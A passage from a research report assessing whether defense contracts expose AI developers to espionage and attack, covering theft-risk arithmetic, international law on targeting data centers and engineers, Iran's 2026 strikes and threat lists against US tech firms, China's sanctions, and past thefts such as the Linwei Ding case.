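The lab cannot break even if the protection covers only the classified deployment. Even perfect security there would leave the lab slightly worse off than before, because the number of attempts on its other systems has risen from 10 to 10.5. On the same assumptions, the lab could break even only if the government also helped protect its ordinary offices and computers, or if the agreement drew attackers away from them.

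If attackers already do all they can to steal from a developer, a government contract adds no attempts, and any protection that comes with it is a net gain. Someone who believes this of China and OpenAI should therefore be fairly relaxed about the exposure from a contract, at least when it comes to stolen weights.

### What nobody has measured

The result depends mostly on how many attempts an agreement adds, how many attempts in total the protection covers, and how much it reduces those attempts' chance of success. Nobody has published a measurement of any of these. The companies don't report how many state operations they face, and an intelligence service wouldn't announce that it had increased its efforts after a contract.

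The success rate is no easier to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but that is only weak evidence about *s*. If a lab faced ten independent attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, it would have a 74 percent chance of going three years without a theft. At 5 percent, the chance would still be 21 percent. A skilled thief might also take the weights without being detected.

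RAND's scores for different methods of attack are not a substitute because they measure something else. Experts rated each method from 1 to 5 against an average technology company with ordinary security. RAND counted an attack as successful if it helped a thief get closer to the weights, even if the thief never obtained them. The experts also disagreed most about the most capable attackers, the ones that matter here.

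There are signs that *s* is well above 1 percent for the best state teams. Security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report. A lab at the third level can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet in its August risk report, Anthropic put state attackers who use new chains of zero-days outside the scope of its current safeguards.

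Extra attackers matter much less when each attempt has a high chance of success, because the lab was likely to lose its weights anyway. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one theft, and fifteen give 96 percent. If government help halved the success rate across the company, the chance with fifteen attempts would fall to 79 percent, which is below the 89 percent before the agreement but still far too high.

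The result also depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. If five new attackers try the same flaw as the first ten, all fifteen will tend to succeed or fail together, so the new ones add less risk than the formula gives. New attackers who come through a contractor's cloud or a cleared employee add more risk, because the lab's existing defenses may not cover those routes.

### Equal chances and unequal losses

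A lab's expected loss can still rise even if its yearly chance of theft stays at 9.6 percent. Suppose, again for illustration, that a successful theft does 50 percent more damage after the agreement because the thief also gets military material. To keep the expected loss the same, the lab must cut the yearly chance to 6.4 percent. With fifteen attempts, that means a success rate of about 0.44 percent per attempt, less than half the original rate.

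Who bears the loss also depends on what is stolen. If a thief takes the weights of a commercial model, the company loses much of what it spent on training. The company may lose very little if the thief instead learns which problems a military command is worried about, but the people serving under that command could be in danger. A lab that considers only its own losses could therefore judge an agreement safe even though it leaves the armed forces worse off.

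## What international law says about spying on and attacking a military supplier

International law treats a government's spying on an AI developer very differently from an attack on it. "Legitimate target" has a legal meaning mainly in war, when it covers military objectives, enemy fighters and civilians who have temporarily lost their protection by taking part in the fighting. Peacetime espionage has no equivalent category because states never agreed on a general ban that would need exceptions.

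### Spying in peacetime

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, by a group of legal experts, is the best-known study of how international law applies to hacking, but it binds no state. It concludes that peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", though the method might, according to *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a guide from the NATO-affiliated research center CCDCOE. Most of the experts thought that an otherwise unlawful hack stays unlawful when its purpose is spying, but a minority would have made an exception for some such hacks.

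A country's own laws usually forbid espionage against it, but they give a company little help against a foreign government. CCDCOE says it is unclear whether a company could challenge the spying state in a domestic court or under an investment treaty. States also disagree about whether the main trade treaty on intellectual property protects trade secrets from government spies. If a foreign government stole a lab's model weights, the lab would largely depend on its own government to respond.

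A private company may have less protection than a public body. Chatham House considers the case of a state agent who hacks a foreign company's computer to demand a ransom. It reasons that the hack may not violate the sovereignty of the company's country, because running that computer is not a power that belongs only to states. If this argument is right, a lab's model could have slightly more legal protection on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos than on the lab's own servers.

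### The pledges of 2015

The main attempt to protect companies came in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding on hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantage to companies or commercial sectors". That November the leaders of the G20 (2015), a group of large economies that includes Russia but not Iran or North Korea, affirmed in nearly the same words that no country should do this.

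The intent clause does not cover spying for national security. American officials wanted this because their own agencies spy abroad. In remarks published by the White House (2015), Obama said that the United States "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain". The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the understanding as the first time any Chinese leader had recognized the American distinction between hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security.

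A defense contract makes it harder for a company to show whether it was spied on for commercial or intelligence purposes. Suppose Chinese military hackers copy the weights of a lab's model, and the model turns up at a Chinese AI company. If the lab sells only to businesses, commercial intent is the obvious explanation. If it also runs its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, the Chinese government can reply that it was studying an American military system, as any intelligence service would. The pledges against commercial spying wouldn't cover the theft of notes from a military briefing.

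Still, the pledges depend on why a government steals, not on who the victim's customers are. A government that stole weights from a Pentagon supplier to help its own companies compete would break its pledge. A government could also claim a security purpose for stealing from a lab with no military customers, since American intelligence chiefs themselves treat AI as strategic. A military contract makes that excuse more believable, which is a fairly small change.

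The wording has other gaps. It covers only theft by computer, so it doesn't apply to a spy who bribes an engineer for a memorized design. The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation said that Beijing was likely aware of it, but being aware of it may not count as "knowingly" supporting it.

### How much the pledges restrained

A company loses little by weakening its claim to a promise that states don't keep. Segal, a cyber policy expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in 2018 that Chinese hacking had dropped after the understanding but that Beijing had since adapted. He cited a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that found China "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" of its pledge to the United States and of similar pledges to Australia and Germany. The institute's *Hacking for ca$h*, in The Strategist, quotes the US Trade Representative's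 March 2018 finding that Chinese cyber espionage against American companies "persists and continues to evolve". A later briefing for G20 leaders, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, judged the threat more significant than ever.

CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, was less sure that China had broken the agreement. It found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that obviously violated the terms, which it noted were vague enough to make a violation hard to prove. An industry source told Inside Cybersecurity that American experts broadly agreed that observable Chinese theft "has decreased but not gone away".

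These accounts are compatible. Visible theft could have fallen because China stole less, because its hackers became better at hiding, or because they moved to victims they had a security excuse to target. The Washington Free Beacon's *China Violated Obama-Xi Agreement to Halt Cyber Theft* reports that Admiral Mike Rogers, then head of the NSA, told senators that hackers in China had continued to steal from "American businesses, universities, and defense industries". The thefts from the defense industry may not have broken the pledge.

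The pledges probably prevented some theft for a while. But they look too weak for a lab to treat losing their protection as a major drawback of military work.

### When a building becomes a military objective

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has far more detailed rules. It applies once fighting between states begins, and it divides all objects into military objectives and civilian objects, which nobody may attack. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains a two-part test for a military objective:

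1. By its "nature, location, purpose or use", the object must make "an effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it, in the circumstances at the time, must offer "a definite military advantage".

The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but Schmitt and Klonowska explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that the same rules bind them as customary law, which applies to states without a treaty. "Use" means present use, and "purpose" means intended future use. A company's contract with an army does not count as either, because the object itself must be serving the armed forces or be certain to do so later. Signing with the Pentagon therefore doesn't make a developer's buildings military objectives, though what the developer then runs inside them may.

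Lawyers disagree about how closely an object must be linked to the fighting to count as a military target. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, the object's contribution can be indirect. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a close connection between the object's use and the fighting. It also rejects attacks meant to weaken an enemy's economy or frighten its leaders, unless the object qualifies as a target on other grounds.

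Even when the target is a military objective, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The precautions rule also requires the attacker to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce that harm. If the attacker doubts whether an object is military, the prevailing view is that it must treat the object as civilian.

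An attack in a country outside the conflict must also respect the UN Charter's strict limits on force, as Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) point out in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a report for the ICRC and the Geneva Academy. An unprovoked missile strike on a data center in Virginia would violate the Charter whatever its computers were doing.

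### A data center that runs a military model

During a war, a frontier model might answer questions for a military command from servers in one building. According to an article in Just Security, processing intelligence, supporting operational planning and running military AI all count as effective contributions to military action. Storing personnel records for civilian employees who play no part in military capability, such as the US Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers, does not count.

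The second part of the test depends on what the attacker would gain. Cloud companies can move work from a damaged site to another almost at once, and Greipl and colleagues think this may make a definite advantage hard to show. Schmitt and Klonowska think hitting one of several sites still offers a definite but small advantage. On the first view, a well-backed-up data center may remain a civilian object, which cannot lawfully be attacked, while on the second it is a military objective, but the attacker can't justify much civilian harm. A model on an isolated military network may have fewer backup sites than a commercial one, which would help the attacker's case.

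The sites where developers train their models are harder to classify. Schmitt and Klonowska say that a data center needs a current or planned military role, such as updating a model the military has deployed, to count as a military objective. Having trained the model before deployment isn't enough. An attacker might also compare the site to an arms factory, since the ICRC accepts that an effect on the production of war matériel can supply the necessary link to military action. The comparison is fairly strong for a site that builds a custom military version of a model and weak for one that trains a general model that soldiers happen to use.

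The use of OpenAI's model at Los Alamos probably makes no legal difference, because a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons would be an obvious candidate for attack in a major war even without the model.

### A data center shared with civilians

Many commercial data centers serve banks, hospitals and shops from the same building. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, the whole building can qualify if military use of part of it passes the test. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, says data centers should not be lawful targets, but also says governments and operators must take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets.

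The sharper dispute is over the civilian servers. The United States and Israel hold that when an attacker can't hit the military part of a building without damaging the rest, the entire building is the target and the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers as civilian harm. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count that damage and look for a way to avoid it, perhaps by using a cyber operation to cut off only the military's access. An enemy of the United States could therefore cite the American position to justify a strike on an American cloud company.

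Under both views, the attacker must count harm to the people inside and nearby, as well as foreseeable indirect harm. If a strike takes a hospital's systems offline and patients die, those deaths count. Trouble accessing a bank account doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

The obvious remedy is to keep military and civilian users on separate machines, preferably in separate buildings. The ICRC advises armed forces not to store military data on a commercial cloud that lacks such separation. Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which built a dedicated military data center. When North Korea attacked the center in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. The Pentagon's classified networks may give similar protection to an AI developer's ordinary customers if their servers are in separate buildings, but public documents do not make clear whether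 they are.

Doubt about whether a military uses a given data center is likely to be common, because outsiders rarely know what the center hosts. Schmitt and Klonowska found no public information on whether any military was using the Amazon data centers that Iran struck in March 2026. If no military was using them or soon would be, the strikes were unlawful.

### Attacks on the model itself

A wartime saboteur might corrupt a model's weights without damaging the building. Weights are data, and lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" under Article 52 and whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage is an "attack". The ICRC reports that many states count operations that disable computer systems as attacks, while others read the word more narrowly or have not decided.

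If the narrow readings are right, the most detailed targeting rules would not apply to a saboteur who altered a purely commercial model. The saboteur's government would still have to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which the ICRC thinks would rule out disruptive operations against civilian data. If the broad readings are right, a commercial model is a protected civilian object, but it would probably lose its legal protection against wartime sabotage if a military command used it to help plan operations. A saboteur who corrupted a base model shared by military and civilian versions would still have to weigh the harm to civilian users.

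Copying the weights is different, because the original still works. Neither dispute would turn theft into an attack.

### A developer's headquarters

An office where a company's staff write software, sell subscriptions and negotiate with the Pentagon is a civilian object. In the ICRC's view, neither the company's importance to the American economy nor its fame changes that. Research there might later help American forces, but a hypothetical future advantage isn't enough to justify an attack.

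The case changes if staff at the headquarters help to run a military system during the fighting. OpenAI keeps control of the safety software in its classified deployment, and a team that maintained such software for a command at war might give its office a military use. The attacker would still need to expect a definite military advantage from destroying the developer's offices, and a model on a network cut off from the internet would presumably keep working without them, at least until it needed repairs. The expected harm to hundreds of employees with no connection to the military work would also weigh heavily in the proportionality calculation.

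### An engineer who works with a command

People come under a separate rule. Article 51 of the same treaty, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define direct participation. In 2009 the ICRC proposed three conditions, all of which an act must meet, and Greipl and colleagues report that the Tallinn Manual's experts generally agreed with them:

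- **Harm.** The act is likely to hurt the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things protected from attack.
- **Direct causation.** The act itself causes the harm, or forms an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- **Link to the conflict.** The act is specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

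Workers who make and sell weapons don't meet these conditions, and most AI developers' employees are even further from the fighting. The engineers OpenAI agreed to place within military commands come closer to meeting them. An engineer who installs the model in a supply office during peacetime builds up a military's capacity, which is not direct participation, but one who adjusts the model during a campaign so that it ranks that night's targets probably loses protection from attack while doing so.

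Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) considers the similar case of Palantir engineers who configure the company's software alongside military clients. It concludes that an engineer who helps operate targeting software in a live campaign may be participating directly in hostilities, even without knowing which strikes will follow. Human resources staff and engineers who work on Palantir's general infrastructure stay protected.

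Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, would instead consider how critical the person's work is to the use of force, and has argued that Iranian nuclear scientists could meet the causation condition. The ICRC's guidance explicitly rejects indispensability as sufficient. The disagreement could matter a great deal to AI researchers. Völkerrechtsblog warns that on Schmitt's reasoning, an attacker could claim the right to kill any specialist with critical expertise at a technology firm vital to a state's targeting, which might include someone who had never visited a military base.

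If it is unclear whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities, an attacker must presume that they are not, although the Tallinn Manual records disagreement on this point. The presumption protects an engineer from being targeted individually, but not from an attack on their workplace. If a civilian engineer works at a combatant command's headquarters, which is a military objective, an enemy that bombs it has to count the engineer only as possible incidental harm.

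### Permission and behavior

Commanders can break these rules or invoke them to justify an attack. Lawfare warns that parties to a conflict may claim that a technology company's infrastructure makes an effective contribution to military action. A military deployment gives them a basis for that claim, whether or not the claim would survive careful legal review. A state may also leave a lawful target alone because it fears retaliation.

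Intelligence services need no legal permission to take an interest in a company, and its headquarters can be a good place to recruit a spy even if no army may lawfully bomb it.

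## Whom adversaries name and strike

In 2026 Iran bombed commercial data centers, published lists of companies it meant to attack and gave reasons for choosing them. Comparing those choices with the companies' military work is a rough test of whether defense contracts make a company more likely to be targeted. China has also named companies, but only to restrict trade with them.

### The strikes of 1 March

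The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. RUSI, a British defense think tank, describes this as the first use of physical weapons against the public cloud, the shared computers that businesses rent over the internet. Russia had attacked the satellite company Viasat in 2022, but by hacking.

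Amazon said the strikes damaged its buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage, The Intercept reported. The strikes disrupted banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf for more than a day, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* called the damage moderate, but more than six months later, one damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

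Iranian state television said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, had launched the attacks to "identify the role" of the data centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether American or Israeli forces used the sites.

There are reasons to doubt that American forces were using these data centers. Just Security notes that the United States requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country, unless the data is on Pentagon premises or an official approves an exception. The military might still want a nearby data center to run AI, because answers take longer to arrive from far away, but no public evidence shows that it was using these.

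RUSI suggests three motives for the strikes. Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and hurt American technology shares, to weaken or learn about enemy military systems, or to disrupt ordinary life. Only the second motive depends on military work at the sites, and RUSI thinks Iran would have had little confidence that it would succeed. A researcher writing for Georgia Tech adds that Iran may have been punishing the UAE for its ties to the United States.

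### The March lists

On 11 March, a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Guards and the Iranian army. The same day, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Guards, published a list of "enemy technology infrastructure". CSIS counted 29 sites on the list, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Six belonged to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The timing suggests that Iran was responding to the strike, but CSIS doesn't say whether the strike or the list came first.

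Besides places that might process military data, the list included Amazon and Microsoft offices in Tel Aviv and a development center belonging to the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Euronews (2026).

The Guards issued a broader threat on 31 March. By then American and Israeli strikes had killed many Iranian leaders, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Guards called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). They said they would attack one company facility for every assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. They told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer of them to evacuate.

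They named 18 companies: Cisco, HP, Intel, Oracle, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Nvidia, JPMorgan, Tesla, GE, Spire Solution, G42 and Boeing. G42 is an AI company based in Abu Dhabi.

On 2 April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Oracle's data center in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain in response to the killing of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guards called the Bahrain strike their first action against "espionage" firms. But Iran's central military command said that day's wave of attacks was a response to strikes on the country's steel industry, according to Channels TV's *Iran Claims Strikes On UAE, Bahrain, Israel*.

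Amazon was not among the 18 companies that both Commersant and bne IntelliNews list. The Next Web's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) includes Amazon, but it lists 19 names. So when the deadline for the 18 companies passed, the Guards claimed a strike on a company they had left off that list. Amazon's sites had been on the 11 March list, so the Guards may have thought they didn't need to name it again.

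### The threat to OpenAI's campus

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on either list. The Guards threatened an OpenAI project on 3 April, when Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video showing satellite images of Stargate UAE, an AI data center campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's partners there are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Four of those five had been on the Guards' list three days earlier.

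Zolfaghari threatened that if the United States bombed Iranian power plants, Iran would destroy Israel's energy and communications infrastructure, along with similar companies in the region "with American shareholders", in Tom's Guide's translation. OpenAI had signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon five weeks earlier, but he singled out companies by who owned them. The campus hadn't opened, so it could not have been running models for American forces.

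A ceasefire followed within days and Iran did not carry out the threat, but the project has still suffered. The UAE began to revise its plan for the wider complex because of the war, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one ten-square-mile campus. As of September, OpenAI still had not signed a lease, according to The Wall Street Journal. The damage at Amazon's sites probably worried investors more than the video did, because the damage showed what Iranian drones could do.

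### New reasons, similar targets

On 21 July the Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that this time they were retaliating for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. BTW Media reported that neither Amazon nor the two governments had confirmed the attack, and that Amazon's Bahrain service was already down from earlier damage. Shopifreaks' *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that satellite images showed damage at two sites, but not how severe it was. If the service was already down, the missiles could have done little to disrupt anyone's military operations.

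By autumn Iran was openly threatening economic damage. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned in October that a new war could bring attacks on data centers, AI facilities and internet cables. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November he said such attacks could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers."

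In *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, Stephen N R interprets the November threat as an attempt to make Washington think harder about restarting the war. Rezaei offered no evidence that Iran could do damage on that scale, and the International Energy Agency expects the United States, far from Iran's drones, to account for about half of the world's data center market by 2030.

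Within nine months, Iran had justified attacks or threats against data centers by citing military support, assassinations, its power plants, a nuclear site and the American stock market. The reasons changed far more than the targets did. It looks as though Iran chose targets because they were American, valuable and nearby, then cited whatever grievance was most recent. The military explanation may have been sincere in March, but Iran didn't need it to make the later threats.

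### The companies compared

The table covers the companies most useful for telling the possible explanations apart. The Pentagon cloud contract it lists is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth $9 billion and shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Project Nimbus provides cloud computing to Israeli government bodies, including the defense ministry.

| Company | Known US or Israeli military work | Facilities within Iran's reach | Named or struck |
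|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pentagon cloud contract; Project Nimbus | Data centers in the UAE and Bahrain | Struck 1 March; named 11 March; more strikes claimed in April and July |
| Oracle | Pentagon cloud contract | Data center in Dubai | Named 11 and 31 March; strike claimed 2 April |
| Microsoft | Pentagon cloud contract; past cloud services for an Israeli intelligence unit | Five sites on the 11 March list | Named 11 and 31 March |
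| Google | Pentagon cloud contract; Project Nimbus | Four sites on the 11 March list | Named 11 and 31 March |
| Palantir | Maven, a US military data system | Three sites on the 11 March list | Named 11 and 31 March |
| IBM | Llama for US national security agencies | Six sites on the 11 March list | Named 11 and 31 March |
| Meta | Llama for defense users; Army headsets with Anduril | Some regional presence | Named 31 March |
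| Boeing | Fighter aircraft and munitions | Some regional presence | Named 31 March |
| JPMorgan, Tesla | None obvious | Some regional presence | Named 31 March |
| G42 | None identified | Based in Abu Dhabi | Named 31 March |
| Alibaba | None identified | Small but growing Gulf presence | On neither March list |
| OpenAI | Pentagon prototypes; classified agreement | Unfinished Stargate campus | On neither March list; campus threatened 3 April |
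| Anthropic | Claude on classified networks | None known | On neither March list |

The table is consistent with the idea that contracts attract attacks, but having data centers in the Gulf could also explain the strikes. All four companies in the Pentagon's cloud contract were on the 11 March list, including Amazon and Oracle, the two whose data centers Iran says it struck. A company needs an enormous cloud business to win that contract, and companies with enormous cloud businesses also build data centers in the Gulf.

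Separating the two would require a large American cloud company with Gulf data centers and no military customers, and there doesn't seem to be one. JPMorgan and Tesla are imperfect substitutes. The Next Web found no direct military reason for naming Tesla and took the wider list as a sign that Iran was also aiming at the American economy. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, also founded the AI developer xAI. The Guards did not name xAI, although the Pentagon had cleared its Grok model for classified use.

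Iran attacked in the Gulf because its drones can reach targets there. Microsoft reserves some cloud regions exclusively for the Pentagon, and The Intercept reports that they run from data centers in Iowa and Northern Virginia. Those sites would meet the Article 52(2) test for a military objective much more easily than a shared data center in Dubai, but Iran's drones cannot reach them.

Commersant counts 17 American companies among the 18 that Iran named on 31 March, and the exception, G42, works with Microsoft and OpenAI. Location doesn't explain this pattern, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba also operate in the Gulf. RUSI points out that Iran could have discouraged investment by hitting any foreign company's data center.

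Nationality and location therefore explain most of the pattern. An American AI developer with computers in Abu Dhabi would probably be in danger during a war with Iran even if it had turned down the Pentagon, while a Pentagon contractor whose computers were all in Ohio would be out of range. Contracts may still influence which American company Iran hits first, but there have been too few strikes to tell.

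Some companies' military work could also endanger the whole industry. On 31 March the Guards accused American AI companies as a group of helping to kill Iranians. If some companies' contracts give Iran a reason to threaten all of them, a single lab couldn't escape that danger by declining a contract, so the danger wouldn't count toward the exposure claim.

### Why Claude's maker was missing

Anthropic is the hardest case to explain if Iran picks companies by what they do for the American military. Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026) described Claude in mid-March as the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one then operating on its classified systems. The Intercept wrote that American forces had reportedly used Claude to speed up airstrikes on Iran. Washington had just blacklisted Anthropic, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military up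 to six months to stop using its model. If Iran had ranked AI companies by their contribution to the war, Anthropic would surely have been near the top.

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's absence from the list is that it had nothing in the Gulf to bomb. The Intercept notes that Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon data center in Indiana. The Guards may also have wanted names that would frighten investors, and the public couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Or the people who wrote the list may have known Apple and Tesla better than Anthropic. Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon could also have made it less useful to portray as an enemy, though nothing Iran has said supports that.

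Iran might have seen an attack on Amazon as an attack on the computers that run Claude. Just Security presumes that the military's use of Claude relied on Amazon data centers, though it doubts that American forces would run their most sensitive work on servers outside US territory or bases. If Iran did reason this way, Anthropic's military work endangered its supplier's buildings. An AI developer that rents computers from a supplier can shift some of the physical risk from its contracts onto that supplier, and an attack can also disrupt services that the supplier's other customers depend on, such as banking apps.

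None of this proves that Iran had no interest in Anthropic, because Iran's lists were poor guides to what it would attack. Amazon was not on the 31 March list but was targeted less than three days later. Iran later claimed data center strikes on only two of the companies it had named.

Iran had good reason to name more sites than it could hit, because a threat can empty an office or delay an investment without using up a missile. In an Al Jazeera article republished as Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), Andreas Krieg of King's College London says he takes Rezaei's warning seriously, but he distinguishes Iran's ability to cause significant disruption from an ability to destroy the Gulf's digital infrastructure systematically. The published names show whom Iran wanted to frighten. Its hackers may have been working from a different list, which Iran would have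 reason to keep secret.

### China's complaint and its blacklists

On 11 March 2026, China's defense ministry warned the United States against the "unrestricted application of AI by the military". Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said that a future like the one in *The Terminator* could come true. Anthropic had made a related objection when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. The remarks Dawn quotes show that Beijing follows American military AI closely and wants other countries to disapprove of it. But they concern governments' use of AI and name no developer, so they give little indication of which companies China might target.

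Beijing's sanctions name companies. On 8 June the Pentagon added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of "Chinese military companies". Two weeks later, China's finance ministry barred government buyers from purchasing the products of 46 American companies, and its commerce ministry put 10 more on an export control list. The American law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in its analysis *Dueling lists* that the timing strongly suggests retaliation, though Beijing hasn't called it that.

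The export control list has more practical force. It forbids anyone, in any country, to supply the listed companies with Chinese-origin goods that have both civilian and military uses. None of the ten is an AI developer:

- **Rare earths:** MP Materials and USA Rare Earth.
- **Drones and related technology:** Aveox, Red Cat Holdings, Teal Drones, Jaia Robotics and IMSAR.
- **Older defense and aerospace businesses:** Ball Aerospace & Technologies, Oshkosh Defense and L3Harris Maritime Services.

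The 46 companies under the purchasing ban include Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Anduril and the drone maker Shield AI. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes them as mostly defense contractors, together with newer drone manufacturers. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* describes them as defense contractors, their affiliates and defense technology companies. Neither firm mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Neither prints all 46 names, so an AI developer could still be on the list, but the descriptions make that unlikely.

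Beijing had already blacklisted Anduril in 2025, but apparently not its AI partners, Meta and OpenAI. Squire Patton Boggs says earlier Chinese measures over American arms sales to Taiwan had affected most of the 46. Beijing seems to sanction companies for arms sales to Taiwan more than for military work in general, so it might treat an AI developer that sold directly to Taiwan's armed forces differently from one that supplied only the Pentagon.

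The absence of AI developers could also have a commercial explanation. An export ban hurts a drone maker that needs Chinese magnets, but it would do much less to a company that mainly makes software. This can't fully explain why the purchasing ban leaves them out. Squire Patton Boggs considers that ban largely symbolic because the big arms makers had almost no sales to the Chinese government, and Beijing could have made the same gesture against OpenAI as it did against Lockheed Martin.

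Arnold & Porter suggests that Beijing was avoiding a serious escalation. The Pentagon had listed Chinese consumer technology companies, but China's response was mostly limited to defense, where the two countries already traded very little, and rare earths. Adding Google or Meta would have widened the dispute. On this view, Beijing left out the AI developers because they were too important to target without provoking a fight, so their omission offers little reassurance about espionage.

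The sanctions omit the developers whose models, according to the American agencies' September advisory, Chinese companies had been distilling. A government has little reason to blacklist a company whose technology its own industry wants, and sanctions could prompt that company to guard its secrets more carefully. China's head of state security publicly named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but he cited their hacking abilities rather than their work for the Pentagon.

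## Recorded theft and intrusion before and after the agreements

Iran and China chose which companies to name publicly. Spies and thieves try to keep their work secret, so the cases that have come to light are better evidence of what attackers want from an AI lab. Some of these cases predate November 2024, when Meta and Anthropic announced the first of the defense agreements. If military work changed what draws attackers to the labs, some of the later attackers should have been after military material.

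### Before the agreements

By April 2023 a hacker had got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and had copied details of how the company designs its AI. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. It didn't tell the FBI either, because it did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government (Fortune, 2024), so it made that judgment without the agencies best placed to check it.

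Linwei Ding's theft from Google is much better documented. Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding got involved with a Chinese technology company that offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, which proposed to train large AI models.

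In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Gekker and colleagues relied on that verdict when they used the case as a leading example of spying on AI labs, but on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Prosecutors had not proved the connection to a foreign state that the charge requires, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found evidence only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Ding's sentence for the thefts was one day short of a year.

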